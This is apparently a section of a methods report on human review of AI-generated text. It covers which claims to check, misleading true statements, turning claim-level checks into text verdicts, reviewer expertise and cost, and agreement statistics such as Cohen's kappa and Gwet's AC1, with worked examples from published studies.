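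Reviewers disagree about which claims are worth checking. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), pairs of annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field judged 958 scientific claims. They agreed on whether a claim was worth checking in 77% of cases, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.29. If reviewers each choose which claims to check, their verdicts on a text may differ just because they checked different claims. It is better to give them all the same list of claims at the start and let them add to it.

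Marking a claim as wrong may not show where the error is. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a summary which says that the police ordered Amazon to cease operations. In the source, the company was Philips and the police let it continue. An editor who sees only that the claim is wrong cannot tell whether to correct the company, the order or both. Highlighting words has a similar weakness, since people highlight different words for the same error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues instead write a short description of each error, such as "the summary refers to Amazon, but the text says it was Philips". This takes longer but helps whoever corrects the text.

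### Permitted sources, and when to stop searching

The generation goal should specify whether claims must agree with a particular document or with the world at large. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, checked summaries of cancer research against the original titles and abstracts. They counted a true statement as unfaithful if it was missing from the source. A panel of LLMs put the rate of hallucinations (here, content that the source does not support) at 40.6% in summaries written by people for the general public, and at 9.6% in scientific summaries written by LLMs. The human writers are unlikely to have made up that much. Stenzl and colleagues suggest that they added background to help lay readers.

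*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 LLM responses based on supplied passages, has labels that work for both standards. Its annotators marked unsupported details as hallucinations even when they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. They gave these cases a second label, "implicit_true", so that anyone who cares only about real-world truth can ignore them.

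When reviewers check a text against general knowledge of the world, they need a rule for when to stop searching. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, had the annotators of their HELM dataset search Wikipedia first, then Google if Wikipedia had nothing relevant. The annotators could not use chatbots. If neither Wikipedia nor the top 20 search results confirmed a sentence, they marked it "unverifiable". This rule keeps reviewers' effort roughly equal; otherwise, a persistent reviewer will verify claims that a hurried one gives up on. Because search results change, reviewers should record the search terms and date with each verdict.

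Su and colleagues kept only the items in HELM on which both annotators agreed. This probably removed many of the hardest sentences, so a detector may do better on HELM than on ordinary LLM output.

Further searching often fails to settle whether a claim is true. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims, each against as many as ten search results, and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. The team then rechecked 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading full web pages and running new searches. One turned out to be supported and one was weakly contradicted. The other 13 remained inconclusive, two of them because they were too vague to check. One of these two described archaeologists finding Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon", without naming the archaeologists or the year.

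A second check is more useful when software made the first decision. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. A team with limited time for manual checks should therefore start with the claims the software marked "unsupported", at least if its main worry is discarding good texts.

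### True statements that mislead

Omission is the classic way to mislead with true statements. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partially true statement that intentionally leaves out details which would significantly change its meaning. Its example is a headline that said electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census but left out that the government would provide them. A reviewer of generated text can drop "intentionally" from the definition, since the effect on the reader is the same with or without intent.

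A text can also mislead by changing the order of events that did happen. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes. An LLM split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the LLM wrote a smooth new story in the shuffled order. In one illustration, a man's violence comes before a breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The reordered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

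Zheng and colleagues then tested automatic evaluators with a score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks small facts one at a time, scored 50.5. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, scored 64.2. Newer models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but a stronger model won't fix a method that never checks the order of events. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which checks the sequence of events as well as the individual facts, outperformed the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

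Human reviewers can apply the same fix by adding relationships of time, cause and comparison to their list of claims. In MANYFAKE, the fake news corpus described earlier, this matters most for the "fact mismatch" strategy. Wang and colleagues took a true claim and used software to find the most similar background summary from a *different* fact-check. The model then wrote an article combining the two. A reviewer could find support for the claim and for much of the background without noticing that the two are unrelated.

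Omissions are harder to list because they are not in the text. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark of news previews that mislead by omission, compares each preview with the full story. It includes only stories whose previews a reader could not properly interpret without answers to broader questions such as "Why did this happen?" and "How will it unfold?". A reviewer can ask these questions about any article. For the Elmsworth paragraph, asking why Harper's closed leads the reviewer to the owner's retirement.

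The most practical way to check whether a text is misleading is to write down, in one sentence, what an ordinary reader would conclude from it, and then check that sentence like any other claim. A second reviewer can assess "The cycle lane is killing the High Street", but not "the tone seems slanted". Every article leaves things out, so an omission should count as a defect only if the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion and appears in the permitted sources.

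### From claim verdicts to a text verdict

A text usually gets the label of its worst claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to sentences in long research reports written by AI systems. A sentence is "contradictory" if a reliable source contradicts any of its claims and no equally strong source supports that claim. It is "inconclusive" if it has no such claim but at least one is unresolved, and "supported" only if every claim is supported. Su and colleagues apply the same rule to passages, labelling a whole passage hallucinated if any sentence in it is.

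This suits a class of accurate texts but not a class of fake ones. The verdict has to follow the generation goal:

| Generation goal | The text passes if |
|---|---|
| Accurate report | The evidence supports every claim, and the overall impression is fair |
| Story presenting a given false claim as true | The text asserts that claim, and the evidence contradicts it |
| Report with one small alteration | The evidence contradicts the altered claim and supports all the others |
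| Misleading story built from true facts | The evidence supports every claim but not the conclusion a reader would draw |

When the worst claim decides, long texts fail far more often than short ones. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a text of 20 claims contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a text with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a text with 50 claims has a 64% chance. "98% of claims are correct" and "a third of the articles contain an error" can therefore describe the same corpus, so a quality figure is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it counts claims or articles.

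In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024), four scientists reviewed 403 sentences that GPT-4 had written about 20 sets of genes, or about 20 sentences per set. They counted a sentence as verified only if they found evidence in the literature for every fact in it, and 354 sentences (88%) passed. If the other 49 had been spread at random, only one or two of the 20 sets would have had no unverified sentences. Most of the 49 were speculation, such as a statement that a protein "may be affected" by a process, and 15 gave a gene the wrong function. A team might reasonably keep the speculative sentences and correct the others.

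In practice, errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong in the same article. In 100 texts of 20 claims each, a 2% error rate means 40 wrong claims, which could be spread across 40 texts or confined to 2 that are completely false. Niu and colleagues' data show some clustering. Their annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated passages in 17,790 responses, an average of 0.8 per response. If these passages had been scattered at random, about 55% of the responses would have contained at least one, but only 43% did. Differences between tasks explain part of this gap, since responses that turned structured data about businesses into prose had far more errors than the others.

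The rule also magnifies the effect of reviewers' mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of accurate claims will reject 18% of accurate 20-claim texts, if those mistakes are independent. It is therefore worth rechecking a claim before rejecting a long text because of it.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers agree more often on whether a text contains errors than on where the errors are. In *RAGTruth*, two annotators labelled each response independently, and their verdicts matched for 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of marked passages. A third reviewer checked the cases where they differed widely. Two people may therefore reject the same article after noticing different errors, which matters if the team intends to repair faulty texts rather than discard them.

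Reviewers also find it harder to agree on whether a text is factually correct than on whether it looks trustworthy. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) generated short web pages to test how AI search agents handle bad sources. Three annotators checked 50 of the pages, with at least two judging each. They agreed 93.8% of the time on whether a page looked trustworthy and 81.2% of the time on whether it was factually correct.

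Most mismatches with the intended labels were pages meant to be factual that annotators judged non-factual. This happened in 13 of 69 judgments, while annotators judged pages meant to be false as factual in only 1 of 31. The difference is understandable, because a single error makes a page non-factual, and the false pages had severe errors, such as describing Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer. Even so, the annotators commented that some of the false pages would seem plausible to non-specialists. Agreement would probably be lower in a corpus where each article has one small alteration.

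Reviewers agree less often on medical and scientific claims, even when they know the field. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two medical doctors checked individual facts in generated conclusions against systematic reviews. They discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines after the first round, but agreed on only 69% of the facts across both rounds.

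| Study | What reviewers judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau and colleagues | Whether a page looks trustworthy | 93.8% | 0.86 |
| Rousseau and colleagues | Whether a page is factually correct | 81.2% | 0.64 |
| Song and colleagues | Claims against supplied search results (three reviewers) | 82% | 0.73 |
| *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* | Scientific claims | 72% | 0.30 |
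| *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | Facts in health conclusions | 69% | 0.52 |
| Stenzl and colleagues | Facts in cancer-research summaries | Not given | 0.36 to 0.43 |

In the cancer study, human experts reviewed 631 facts and could choose "Fact ok", "Fact partly ok", "Hallucination", "Nonsense" or "Unable to judge". Stenzl and colleagues counted the first two labels as acceptable and the next two as unacceptable. They left out the 99 facts that only one person had reviewed and the 13% labelled "Unable to judge". The experts' agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, even with just two categories and only facts they felt able to judge. Counting partly wrong facts as acceptable would also be too lenient for a corpus in which small errors matter.

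In Song and colleagues' study, the three annotators disagreed on 9 of the 50 claims that all of them had judged. The team identified four causes. Sometimes an annotator made a mistake, such as misreading a name. Sometimes annotators interpreted the wording differently, such as whether "can" in a claim was equivalent to "could" in the evidence. Some claims were long and complex. In the remaining cases, the evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and an annotator missed the connection.

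Each cause of disagreement has its own remedy. A second reader catches slips, the rubric can settle recurring questions of wording, and reviewers can usually split long claims. When the evidence is indirect, reviewers should write down the inference so that others can follow it. Song and colleagues' three annotators all saw the same search results, an advantage many reviewers lack. Reviewers who do their own searching have a further reason to disagree.

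### Who should do the checking

Papers use "expert" for people who know the subject, people trained in the annotation task, and the dataset's own authors. These three groups catch different errors.

Subject specialists notice statements that sound right but are not. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists who reviewed LLM answers to questions about scholarly work found conflated technical concepts and plausible statements that would mislead non-experts. One answer compared older and newer studies in such general terms that it left out the main methodological advance, an omission that a non-specialist could have overlooked even after verifying everything in the answer.

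Still, people who know a field can miss errors in texts about it. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students with first-author publications on the topics of the reports they reviewed, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The students judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Since 120 of the 143 contained deliberate errors, someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The students must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, because they made 56 mistakes and only 23 of the hidden claims were true. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds in which they examined verdicts and evidence from AI agents, though such help can also mislead reviewers.

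Expertise can be very narrow. In pilot work, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, another branch of language-model research. A second reviewer from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Faculty members tended to be less attentive to fine details than PhD students.

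Trained annotators are a sensible choice when the evidence comes with the text. For *RAGTruth*, Niu and colleagues hired people with degrees in English, communications or similar fields because the work was to compare each response closely with the supplied passages. Such training helps with what *RAGTruth* calls "subtle conflicts", in which the response replaces a word with one that has different implications or severity. It is less useful when the reviewer must decide which of two medical sources is out of date.

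Professional fact-checkers are skilled at finding published evidence, but they can reach different conclusions from specialists. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) gave medical experts and fact-checkers the same 834 sections of medical chatbot answers, selected mainly because earlier reviewers, or a reviewer and an LLM judge, had disagreed about them. The two groups reached the same verdict on about 73% of the sections. In most of the other cases, the medical expert saw an error and the fact-checker did not, perhaps because experts also draw on their training. Some sections went to two people from the same group. Medical experts agreed with each other on 81% of these and fact-checkers on 67%, though the sections judged by two experts were not the same as those judged by two fact-checkers. All of these percentages would probably be different for ordinary sections.

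Few studies directly compare experts and untrained crowdworkers on factual checks. The closest recent evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), in which 165 crowdworkers in the United States classified 20 texts, half of them easy and half difficult. The crowdworkers agreed with the study's human coders consistently less than LLMs did. The task was general text classification, which needs no searching, so this is only indirect evidence about fact-checking, but it suggests that adding more untrained reviewers is a poor substitute for training a few.

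Authors understand the generation goal better than anyone they could hire. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did all their own annotation because they considered the task too hard for crowdworkers. Using an LLM to suggest possible errors, they found errors in 128 of 500 news summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent with their sources. They also dropped 181 examples in which they could not decide whether a suggestion was a real error. But authors have an interest in a good result, and they may read into a text what they meant the model to write. They can reduce the risk of such misreading by hiding the intended and automatic labels while they work, as the two auditors of VeriScore's verdicts did.

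### Time and cost

Huang and colleagues are among the few teams that report how long their reviews took. Their dataset of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. At the average pay of about $30 an hour, that is roughly $13 per claim. On the main test set, the first unaided round took about two-thirds of the experts' time. The claims were difficult, and some took hours. The reviewers' attention declined noticeably over long sessions.

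News articles are easier to check, but they contain many claims. Song and colleagues counted 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of passages from recent non-fiction books. At the same density, a 450-word article with 20 sentences would contain about 46 claims. At one minute per claim, one reviewer would need 368 hours to check 480 such articles, the number that each MANYFAKE reviewer read. At the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid, this would cost $9,200 per reviewer.

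A team that can't check every claim has to choose which ones to check. Huang and colleagues sampled 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong. For a generated news article, the reviewer could check the claim that determines the label, any names, numbers and quotations, and the conclusion a reader would draw. The record should list the claims nobody checked, so later users don't mistake them for verified ones.

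## Measuring agreement between reviewers

The two researchers who checked MANYFAKE gave the same verdict on 93.5% of the articles. Reviewers could agree this often without reading the articles, since two people who each flagged 3% of them at random would agree on 94%. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each reviewer flagged a text, which chance-corrected measures try to take into account.

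When two reviewers either flag or pass each text, their verdicts fit into four counts:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | a | b |
| First reviewer passes | c | d |

With n texts in total, raw agreement is

Pₒ = (a + d) / n.

The first reviewer's flagging rate is p₁ = (a + b) / n, the second's is p₂ = (a + c) / n, and p is the average of the two. Most chance-corrected measures have the form

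(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as the chance model predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The measures differ in how they calculate Pₑ:

| Measure | Chance agreement, Pₑ | Assumption about chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Each reviewer flags at random, at their own rate |
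| Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | Both reviewers flag at random, at the same rate |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | Reviewers guess on only some texts, and on fewer when one verdict dominates |

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement (1 − Pₒ) and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With two reviewers and no missing verdicts,

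Dₑ = 2p(1 − p) × 2n / (2n − 1).

The last factor is a small-sample correction. Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that without it, alpha would be identical to the version of kappa that uses a shared flagging rate, and that the two converge as the sample grows. Cohen's kappa keeps the two annotators' flagging rates separate, so alpha is only approximately equivalent to it, although James describes the two measures as equivalent for two annotators.

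Cohen's kappa works only for two reviewers. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups by calculating the share of reviewer pairs who agree on each text and averaging that share over all texts. For two reviewers, it is the same as an older measure, Scott's pi. Krippendorff's alpha also works for any number of reviewers, and it can handle missing verdicts and give partial credit when ratings on a scale are close but not identical.

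### Why kappa falls when nearly every text passes

Suppose two reviewers check 100 articles about Elmsworth and disagree on 10, with each of them flagging 5 that the other passes. Their raw agreement is 90% however many articles are defective, but kappa depends heavily on how many they both flag:

| Both flag | Only one flags | Both pass | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
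| 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the first row, each reviewer flags half the articles, so they would agree on 50% by chance. In the second, each flags 10%, and chance agreement rises to 82%. Perfect agreement would be 18 percentage points above chance, and the reviewers' agreement was 8 points above it. Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

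The low values are less paradoxical if one looks at the flagged texts alone. Agreement on flags is the chance that, when one reviewer flags a text, the other does too. It equals 2a / (2a + b + c), which is 90% in the first row, 50% in the second and zero in the third. It is also related to Fleiss' kappa by simple algebra:

agreement on flags = p + (1 − p) × kappa.

When reviewers flag few texts, kappa is only slightly lower than their agreement on flags, while AC1 stays close to raw agreement. A low kappa for a mostly sound corpus therefore usually means that the reviewers agree that most texts are fine but disagree about which ones are defective.

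One or two texts can also change kappa a lot. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would act on false notices about things like payments and deadlines. Two of the researchers checked 50 notices by answering four yes-or-no questions about each. Their published figures imply that they disagreed on one notice per question. Kappa was 0.79 for three of the questions but 0.66 for the fourth, where one researcher gave the rarer answer for two notices and the other for only one. The paper also reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which always sets chance agreement at 50%. It was 0.96 for all four questions.

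### What kappa would be for MANYFAKE

Wang and colleagues report the raw agreement and the number of flagged articles, but not the four counts. The researchers agreed on 449 of the 480 articles and differed on 31. The number of articles they both flagged is missing, and it depends on what Wang and colleagues mean by 49 flagged items.

If 49 is the number that at least one researcher flagged, then both flagged 18 and only one flagged the other 31. (The 18 unverifiable articles need not be the same 18.) Suppose the 31 single flags were split evenly. Each researcher then flagged about 33.5 articles, or 7.0%, and

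Pₑ = 0.0698² + 0.9302² = 0.870,

kappa = (0.935 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) = 0.50.

For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.0698 × 0.9302 = 0.130, so

AC1 = (0.935 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130) = 0.93.

An uneven split would make little difference. If the same researcher had made all 31 single flags, kappa would be 0.51.

The 49 could also be roughly the number that each researcher flagged, or the number that both flagged:

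| Meaning of "49 flagged" | Flagged by both | Kappa (95% interval) | AC1 | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one researcher flagged it | 18 | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.65) | 0.93 | 54% |
| Each researcher flagged about 49 | 33 or 34 | 0.65 (0.53 to 0.76) | 0.92 | 68% |
| Both researchers flagged it | 49 | 0.72 (0.63 to 0.81) | 0.92 | 76% |

The first meaning fits the paper's wording best, since the paper gives 49 as the total for the whole review. If that is right, a second reader would have confirmed only about half of either researcher's flags. AC1 is almost the same in all three cases, so publishing it alone would not have helped readers tell the cases apart.

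Landis and Koch's common scale for interpreting kappa calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". MANYFAKE's agreement could fall in either range. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, so the label matters less than the uncertainty about the underlying counts. Wang and colleagues could resolve that uncertainty by publishing the two-by-two table, which would let anyone calculate every measure in this section, for instance with the free R package irrCAC.

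### Low kappas in published checks

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that splits medical answers into single facts and uses an LLM to mark each one true or false. On one test set, four physicians independently judged whether the system's verdicts were correct. All four agreed in 85% of cases, yet Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha were both only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues call these low values an artefact of unbalanced labels, because the system was usually right, so the physicians usually chose "correct".

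This explanation is only partly convincing. The physicians split two against two in 4% of cases, which leaves about 11% with a single dissenter. Together with the kappa of 0.16, these figures imply that the physicians chose "incorrect" in about 5% of their individual judgments, and that when one physician rejected a verdict, another would have rejected it only about one time in five. They agreed well on the system's correct verdicts but hardly at all on its mistakes. The system's reported sensitivity on this set (it caught 47% of the false facts) depends on which verdicts the physicians rejected. They settled the cases by majority vote, with a fifth physician breaking ties, so a different panel could have produced a noticeably different figure.

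Kappa can even be exactly zero when reviewers agree most of the time. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used an LLM to find, label and summarise Reddit posts about harms from AI, and had two researchers check samples of its work:

| What the researchers judged | Items | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a post described an AI harm | 100 | 90.0% | 0.783 | 0.815 |
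| Whether a summary was factual | 100 | 92.0% | 0.292 | 0.910 |
| Whether the label for the person affected was correct | 14 | 85.7% | 0.000 | 0.835 |

The first two rows show how prevalence affects kappa within one study. In the first check, about a third of the posts described a harm, so both verdicts were common and chance agreement was fairly low. In the second check, nearly all the summaries were factual, so kappa was far lower even though raw agreement was slightly higher. The published figures for the summaries fit only one pattern, in which both researchers rejected 2 summaries and just one of them rejected another 8.

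In the third row, one researcher approved all 14 labels and the other rejected two. When one reviewer approves everything, raw agreement and chance agreement under Cohen's model both equal the other reviewer's approval rate, so kappa is zero however many labels the other reviewer rejects. Nobody can tell from those 14 labels whether the two researchers would recognise the same mistakes, and the zero doesn't show that they were careless.

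Unbalanced verdicts are not the only cause of low agreement. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, built MINT, a collection of 10,278 passages of misinformation written by an LLM. For each question in the set, the model wrote a false fact and then rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour, satire and propaganda. Three annotators per text checked 385 of the texts, using the labels "yes", "no" and "unclear":

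| | Preserves the false fact | Matches the assigned style |
|---|---|---|
| Majority said yes | 292 (75.8%) | 305 (79.2%) |
| No majority | 33 (8.6%) | 16 (4.2%) |
| All three agreed | 56.4% | 56.9% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With three annotators, "raw agreement" can mean the share of texts on which all three agreed, or the share on which a pair agreed, averaged over all pairs. The pairwise average was about 68% for the false fact and 70% for the style, much higher than the share on which all three agreed. A paper should specify which measure it reports.

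Becker and colleagues suggest that styles are hard to judge because they overlap and one text can combine several. This doesn't explain why agreement was just as low on whether the text preserved the false fact. Some of the false facts may have been too vague. In the paper's example, the supposed false fact is that a country with the calling code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which leads to confusion about dialling codes. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether a rewritten version preserves this claim.

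The gap between kappa and alpha is also puzzling. If every text had three verdicts and all disagreements counted equally, the two would differ by less than 0.001 in a sample this size. Becker and colleagues must have calculated them differently, perhaps in how they treated "unclear", but they do not explain the difference.

### The dispute over AC1

AC1's defenders argue that a measure of agreement shouldn't fall sharply just because a corpus is good. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec and colleagues, 2017) explains that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1, which leaves reviewers almost no room to do better than chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) found AC1 more stable than kappa on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. Kilem Gwet,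 who devised AC1, co-wrote that paper. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. That stability is an advantage when reviewers find few defects.

Vach and Gerke (2023) object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured. For two verdicts, AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the rate of *disagreement* expected under Fleiss' model. So if raw agreement stays the same while defects become rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises, as in the Elmsworth table. AC1 can also be well above zero when the reviewers' verdicts are unrelated.

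The MANYFAKE figures show how much this matters. Suppose two people had each flagged 7% of the articles at random. They would have agreed on 87% of them, with a kappa of zero and an AC1 of

(0.870 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130) = 0.85.

The researchers' AC1 of 0.93 is better than that, but the improvement is much smaller than it would be over a baseline of zero.

For the same reason, the Landis and Koch labels usually used to describe kappa values don't suit AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls them inappropriate for AC1 and warns that kappa and AC1 values cannot be compared. Researchers still use the labels for AC1. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked data in a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, applied them to both measures, with "almost perfect" starting at 0.81. On that scale, the random flagging in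 the previous paragraph would count as almost perfect agreement.

Vach and Gerke's objection rules out using AC1 as a corrected kappa, but AC1 can still be useful as a stable summary of agreement across all the texts, most of which are sound. Someone checking a generated corpus usually cares more about whether reviewers recognise the same defects, which kappa and agreement on flags measure better.

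Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure of agreement in advance and reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative measure. Choosing in advance prevents a team from calculating several measures and publishing the most flattering. For their check of 50 notices, Kanaan and colleagues set a minimum kappa of 0.60 before annotation began.

### Agreement on the verdict and on the category

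Reviewers may agree that a text is defective but choose different labels for the defect. Agreement on pass or fail and agreement on the category of defect therefore need separate figures.

Early in their study, Kanaan and colleagues had two annotators grade 60 replies that a model wrote after reading a false claim. The grade was 0 if the reply ignored, corrected or declined to act on the claim, 1 if it endorsed the claim, and 2 if it told the user to do something harmful, such as paying a fee. The annotators gave the same grade to 42 of the 60 replies, with a kappa of 0.536. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for grades that are close together, was 0.667. Merging grades 1 and 2 into "acts on the claim" raised kappa to 0.933, because 16 of the 18 disagreements were between those two grades.

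The annotators could thus reliably identify replies that accepted the claim, but could not reliably distinguish endorsement from harmful instructions. Kanaan and colleagues sensibly based their conclusions on the merged grades and reported the share of grade 2 only as a description. However, they chose the merged version after seeing the agreement figures, and because reviewers agreed on it, so the kappa of 0.933 is probably somewhat too high. A new sample would be a fairer test.

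Merging categories can also hide the distinction that matters most. In the same project, two annotators checked the factual accuracy of generated narratives that were supposed to be misleading. On the 60 narratives that both checked, they agreed perfectly about which were problematic (kappa = 1.000). With four categories, kappa was only 0.151, and all the disagreements were about whether a narrative was true or unverifiable. That difference hardly matters for excluding harmful texts, but it is crucial for a fake-news corpus, because a true article has the wrong label and an unverifiable one may not. Across the full audit of 150 narratives, the annotators found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false.

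Category agreement is hard to measure when there are few defects. In MANYFAKE, if both researchers flagged only 18 articles, only those 18 have two categories to compare, and a kappa based on them would be very imprecise. Including the passed articles as another category would enlarge the sample, but the result would mostly reflect agreement on passing.

A similar problem arises when reviewers can select several defects for one text. Most boxes on a long checklist stay empty, and each box that both reviewers leave empty can count as agreement. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators labelled sentences using 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first annotator chose two types that neither of the others chose, yet agreement across all the boxes was 89%. Adding more irrelevant categories would have raised that figure further. Reporting agreement separately for each category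 avoids this problem, as does comparing only the labels that at least one reviewer selected.

### Before adjudication, and with an interval

Reviewers should calculate agreement from their independent verdicts, before any discussion. After adjudication, every text has one agreed verdict, so agreement is always 100%. Dropping ambiguous texts before the calculation also inflates the figure. Wang and colleagues say that the MANYFAKE researchers worked independently, which suggests that the 93.5% is based on verdicts reached before any discussion.

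Comparing reviewers' independent verdicts with their adjudicated ones can show whether objections raised by only one reviewer were justified. In Rowe and colleagues' study, two researchers both rejected 2 of the 100 summaries and disagreed on 8. After discussion, they judged 7 not factual. If the 2 joint rejections stood, they upheld 5 of the 8 contested ones, so most of the lone objections were justified. In a case like this, a second reviewer finds real defects, and accepting every text that either reviewer passed would let them through.

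How a team resolves disagreements can also affect the outcome. Kanaan and colleagues gave a third annotator 20 of the 60 graded replies, including 10 on which the first two annotators had agreed. The third annotator did not know which these were and matched the existing grade on all 10. This made it less likely that the annotator casting the deciding vote was using a different standard.

Agreement figures come from a sample, so they also need a confidence interval. In MANYFAKE, the researchers read 480 articles, but the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.50 still runs from 0.35 to 0.65, because kappa depends mainly on the few dozen articles that somebody flagged. The interval for raw agreement is much narrower, from 91% to 95%. With 14 items, as in one of Rowe and colleagues' checks, almost any value of kappa is too uncertain to interpret.

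One way to calculate an interval is bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the reviewed texts, allowing repeats, and calculating how much the measure varies across them. Kanaan and colleagues drew 2,000 such samples from 180 texts that two annotators had rated for trustworthiness, and reported a kappa of 0.351 with an interval from 0.268 to 0.431.

If several texts come from the same source, the bootstrap should resample whole groups of texts that share a source rather than single texts. MINT's 385 audited texts came from only 60 questions, and a vague false fact could have made reviewers disagree about every version of it. A confidence interval calculated as if the 385 texts were independent would probably be too narrow.

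### Agreement and correctness

If each text has one correct verdict, a disagreement between reviewers shows that at least one of them is wrong. The two researchers disagreed on 31 of the 480 MANYFAKE articles, and exactly one of them was wrong each time. At least 31 of their 960 verdicts were therefore wrong, an average error rate of at least 3.2%. Their agreement on the other 449 articles doesn't set an upper limit on that rate, because both could have been wrong about any of them.

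Shared habits can raise agreement without improving accuracy. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may increase agreement for the wrong reasons. Two hurried reviewers who approve any article that reads like ordinary news will agree more often than two careful reviewers who check different sources.

Reviewers can also agree on the correct answer to a question that doesn't settle whether the text is fit for use. The MINT annotators judged only whether each text preserved its false fact. Becker and colleagues used two LLM judges to assess whether the text would lead a reader to the wrong answer. Both judges confirmed that the text contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one for only 26.9% of the passages about factual questions. The judges may have been too strict, but even unanimous human agreement that the texts preserved their false facts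 would not have settled that.

Kanaan and colleagues found a similar gap when three annotators judged whether a model had taken a harmful action in 48 trials. The annotators were unanimous on 45, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.913, yet they agreed with the study's automatic score on only about two-thirds. Some differences arose because the score counted only one specified tool for each task, and the model sometimes used another. Others involved messages sent to recipients who could not have received them. The annotators and the software each applied a consistent standard, but the two standards differed, and no agreement coefficient could show which was right.

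To measure how often reviewers are right, a team needs some texts whose correct verdicts it already knows. Huang and colleagues used hidden claims of this kind to measure how often their experts were wrong.

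## Estimating the error rate from a sample

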